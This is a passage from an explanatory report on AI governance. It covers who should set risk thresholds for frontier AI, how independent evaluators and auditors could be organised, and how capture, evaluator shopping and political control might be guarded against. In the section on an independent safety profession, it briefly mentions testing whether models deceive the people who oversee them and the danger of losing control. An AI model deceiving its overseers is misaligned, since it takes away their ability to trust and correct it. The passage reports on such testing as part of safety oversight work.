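A 2024 survey found that experts would rather share the job of setting thresholds than give it to either side (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). Researchers from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. The 166 who took part rated their agreement with up to 98 statements on a five-point scale, and 116 finished the survey.

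Between 126 and 128 experts rated each of five options for who should set thresholds: companies alone, governments alone, the two together, companies now and governments later, and panels of stakeholders. They generally agreed that several groups should set thresholds and that neither companies nor governments should do it alone. They also wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce. But they reached no consensus on how to justify any particular threshold, so a panel of these experts might agree on its membership but not on a number.

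The OECD's network brings together officials, companies, academics and civil society, so its members may be more inclined than other experts to favour panels with the same mix. More than half of the people invited did not take part. Schuett and colleagues warn that the survey did not ask whether thresholds are a good tool, and that its questions may have implied that they are. The options for who should set thresholds did not separate deciding how much risk is tolerable from deciding which test result signals that risk, and someone could reasonably want governments to make the first decision and scientists the second.

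Similar doubts came up at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute brought AI developers together with people from aviation and nuclear power. According to the OECD's account, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants thought that thresholds involve many value judgements, which a precise probability can hide. They wanted governments, developers, academics, civil society and the public to have a continuing role in setting them.

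The same meeting discussed how far other industries can serve as a model. The FAA's limit for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, airlines would need about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure to show from experience that they meet the limit. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the measurable failure rates of individual parts. Some participants objected that frontier AI is too new, and has too many uses, for a similar calculation. Others answered that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. The nuclear precedent is a good reason to start choosing a tolerable risk now, though it does not make the risk easier to estimate.

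Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung had already proposed a way to divide the work in a 2024 paper also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to test. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and for now base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They regard regulators as the most legitimate body to define risk thresholds in the long run, because the public bears the risk.

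Suppose a regulator decided that no model may add more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack. If experts expected five serious attempts a year, the model could raise each attempt's chance of success by about 0.02 percentage points. If they expected 50, the limit would be about 0.002 points. The regulator chose the acceptable risk, but the experts' estimate of the number of attempts still changes the capability threshold tenfold. Koessler and colleagues accept that such estimates are not yet reliable, so they do not want companies to rely on them directly.

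Under their interim arrangement, companies choose the tolerable risk until regulators are ready. Companies could at least publish the figure they use, to give regulators something definite to accept or reject, but most have not.

### Is there an independent AI safety profession?

Every proposal except a purely governmental one depends on people who can judge a frontier model without working for its developer. Some work at METR and at Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people who oversee them. These organisations are capable, but they do not yet form a profession as health physicists do.

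Health physicists have degree courses, certification and a professional society. AI evaluators come from machine learning, computer security, biology and other fields, and nobody needs a licence to use the title. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that a mature system of independent evaluators does not exist, and suggests that governments explore licensing. OpenAI wants CAISI to certify assessors and, in the meantime, has endorsed two California bills, one to designate qualified assessors and the other to set independence rules for AI auditors.

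Evaluators also lack common standards. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes some. It defines an audit as a rigorous check in which outsiders with secure access to confidential information verify a company's claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. It describes four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checking that could detect a company's attempts to deceive the auditor. The levels would indicate how much confidence an audit deserves, but not how much risk an auditor should accept.

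Many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them. In July, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI asked Washington to help plan a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their request was a collective professional opinion that could cost their employers money. But the workers have no body that issues technical limits the way the ICRP does for radiation.

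There are few outside experts, and the same people may be asked to fill several roles. The candidates discussed for scientific adviser to the planned Authority included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, according to 李. Some of the candidates had not yet been approached. If evaluators write the industry's standards as well as test against them, fewer people will be left to criticise the standards and the tests.

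Evaluators' access depends on the companies too. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

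These terms are better than anything ACGIH had when company scientists passed it evidence by telephone. But the comparison with bank examiners is still generous to Anthropic, because the law requires a bank to admit examiners it cannot choose, whereas Anthropic chose METR and granted access voluntarily. An evaluator that expects to need access to the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one.

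A profession also gains influence when its members can withhold approval. A plant owner cannot complete an SSHAC earthquake study until the reviewers sign a closing letter. An AI evaluator can publish a critical report or decline to endorse a model, but no American law makes a release depend on the evaluator's approval. Anthropic's framework would change that by letting an agency act on an evaluator's finding. Evaluators would then have real power, and companies would have a much stronger motive to influence them.

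### Objections and replies

The most common objection to an industry-funded body is that the industry will capture it. Hassabis proposes independent board members to address this, and Anthropic suggests a common fund so that no evaluator depends on one developer. A common fund prevents a single company from punishing an evaluator for a critical report, but it does not help if all the companies want lenient standards.

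Anthropic also worries about "evaluator shopping", in which a developer looks for the most lenient reviewer. Suppose each evaluator has a 5% chance of missing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that tries three evaluators and publishes only the most favourable review then has a 14% chance of getting a dangerous model cleared, or 23% with five evaluators. Anthropic proposes that the government rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random, which would bring the chance back to 5% and also give the government a say in who counts as an expert.

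In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the OpenAI blueprint of the same title, Khan (2026) describes a subtler form of capture. A body that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whoever knows most about the technology, usually the developer. Khan proposes the ordinary procedure for federal rules, which requires public comment and a reason for every change. That procedure would expose lobbying, but it also left OSHA with chemical limits from 1971, and it is too slow for tests that need replacing every three months. An agency could use the full procedure to set the tolerable risk, which should change rarely, and let experts revise the tests more freely.

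A second worry is that large companies will use safety rules to keep out smaller ones. Khan compares compulsory audits to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it catches up with the leaders. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear the planned Authority would shut open-source developers out of writing the standards. The usual reply is to exempt small firms, which the proposals do in different ways. Anthropic's size test would exempt a developer with $400 million of AI revenue and $900 million of research spending, however dangerous its model. Hassabis's benchmarks would cover that model, but also one from a much poorer company that might struggle to pay for the testing. A public fund for testing smaller developers' models would solve that problem better than an exemption.

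Critics of a federal agency fear political control more than regulatory capture. The government gave them evidence in June by forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models even though it had published no standard. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. Amodei wants the power to block limited to the four named dangers, with protection against favouritism. Anthropic's framework adds that an agency must treat equally capable models alike and might have to ask a court for each remedy, with temporary orders in an emergency. Hassabis's plan has the same problem because his standards body would also answer to Washington.

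These protections reduce the danger of a vindictive agency by making every agency weaker. Barring officials from using their own assessment of risk would stop a president from inventing a danger, but it would also stop a competent official from acting on a real one that the evaluator had missed. Letting the agency act on its own assessment for a short period, until a court or a second evaluator reviewed it, would preserve more of the benefit of having a competent agency.

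Government agencies may also lack the staff to use their power. Khan notes that the government lacks the model access, testing methods and specialists that frontier evaluation needs. The shortage matters most under OpenAI's blueprint, which lets developers release a model if its evaluation is unfinished. If CAISI had two teams and each needed 30 days per model, it could evaluate about 24 models a year, and developers could release the 25th without waiting for a result. A company could also gain time by submitting several versions at once.

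OpenAI proposes faster hiring, competitive pay and temporary postings for people from industry. Hassabis thinks industry money is necessary to attract the best people and pay for computing. Neither reply rules out a public tester, since a legislature can charge companies a fee to fund one. Khan adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government team might be quicker and more independent than a new market of private assessors. Under a plan Australia announced in November, a new regulator would enforce the rules and a separate body, the country's AI Safety Institute, would supply the expertise, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has not yet said which companies or models the rules would cover.

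Staff cannot fill every gap. Khan points out that there are still no agreed measures of AI's ability to improve itself or of the danger of losing control. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks CAISI to develop them with the developers' help. Khan is most concerned that if Congress cancelled state laws before the federal tests existed, developers could spend years under neither. Anthropic would let federal law replace state law only if the federal law were at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures, and only for the specific functions it took over.

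### Who chooses the tolerable risk?

None of the five proposals states a tolerable risk or requires anyone to publish one as a number. Amodei's plan comes closest to letting a public authority choose, because the agency could decide what is unacceptable. The restricted version in Anthropic's framework leaves the choice to evaluators. OpenAI's blueprint leaves it to the developer, who must explain publicly how it responded to CAISI's findings.

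In setting the pass mark, Hassabis's standards body would also be deciding how many needless delays are worth accepting, which machine learning cannot determine. Its technical experts might still see the decision as scientific, since it would take the form of a test score. The planned Authority would have the same difficulty with less public input, because no government would have given it an aim. Altman's forum would at least include governments, though a country outside it would have no say in a risk that crosses borders.

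### How much more do the experts know?

Experts have a large advantage on some questions. For example, only someone with access to a model and skill in testing can tell whether it can break into a well-defended network. But specialists know less than their titles suggest about the chance that this ability will lead to a catastrophe, as the forecasts about virology and laboratory work showed.

In the earlier model of delegation, a regulator could accept far more bias from experts who knew most of the answer than from experts who knew little of it. Nobody has measured how much of the answer AI experts know. But they probably know much more of it when they test a capability than when they estimate the risk of catastrophe, so the argument for letting them run the tests is stronger than the argument for letting them decide how much danger to accept.

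Company experts know the most but also have the most at stake. Amodei's and Hassabis's plans are both meant to move knowledge to people with less at stake. Anthropic's framework would give evaluators the unredacted risk report and the developer's most capable models, and would let them publish their disagreements. Hassabis's secret tests would make the body less dependent on the companies' tests. The Authority might achieve something similar if it ran its own tests, but its founders have not yet decided whether it will.

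### Who can overrule them?

Under the fuller version of Amodei's plan, an agency could overrule both the developer and the evaluator, and a court could overrule the agency. The FAA's history shows that legal power is not enough. A congressional investigation in 2020 found that, before two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the FAA had relied too heavily on Boeing employees who approved parts of the plane on its behalf. An AI agency with few specialists could come to depend on developers in the same way.

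Hassabis's plan depends on how Congress writes the oversight rules. If passing the tests became compulsory, a private body would be making rules that bind its members' competitors. After the horse-racing case, the federal overseer would probably need the power to approve the pass mark and to change it on policy grounds. That power would also answer the main objection to leaving the pass mark to technical experts.

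Nobody outside the three companies could overrule the planned Authority, just as no outsider could overrule Responsible Care. The Authority also faces a legal risk that a public regulator would not. If it penalised a rival or coordinated a slowdown among its founders, competition authorities might treat that as a conspiracy. OpenAI's blueprint asks the government for legal certainty so that developers can cooperate on safety. Congress could offer that protection if a public agency is allowed to reject the Authority's standards, which would give the companies a reason to accept the oversight they originally sought.
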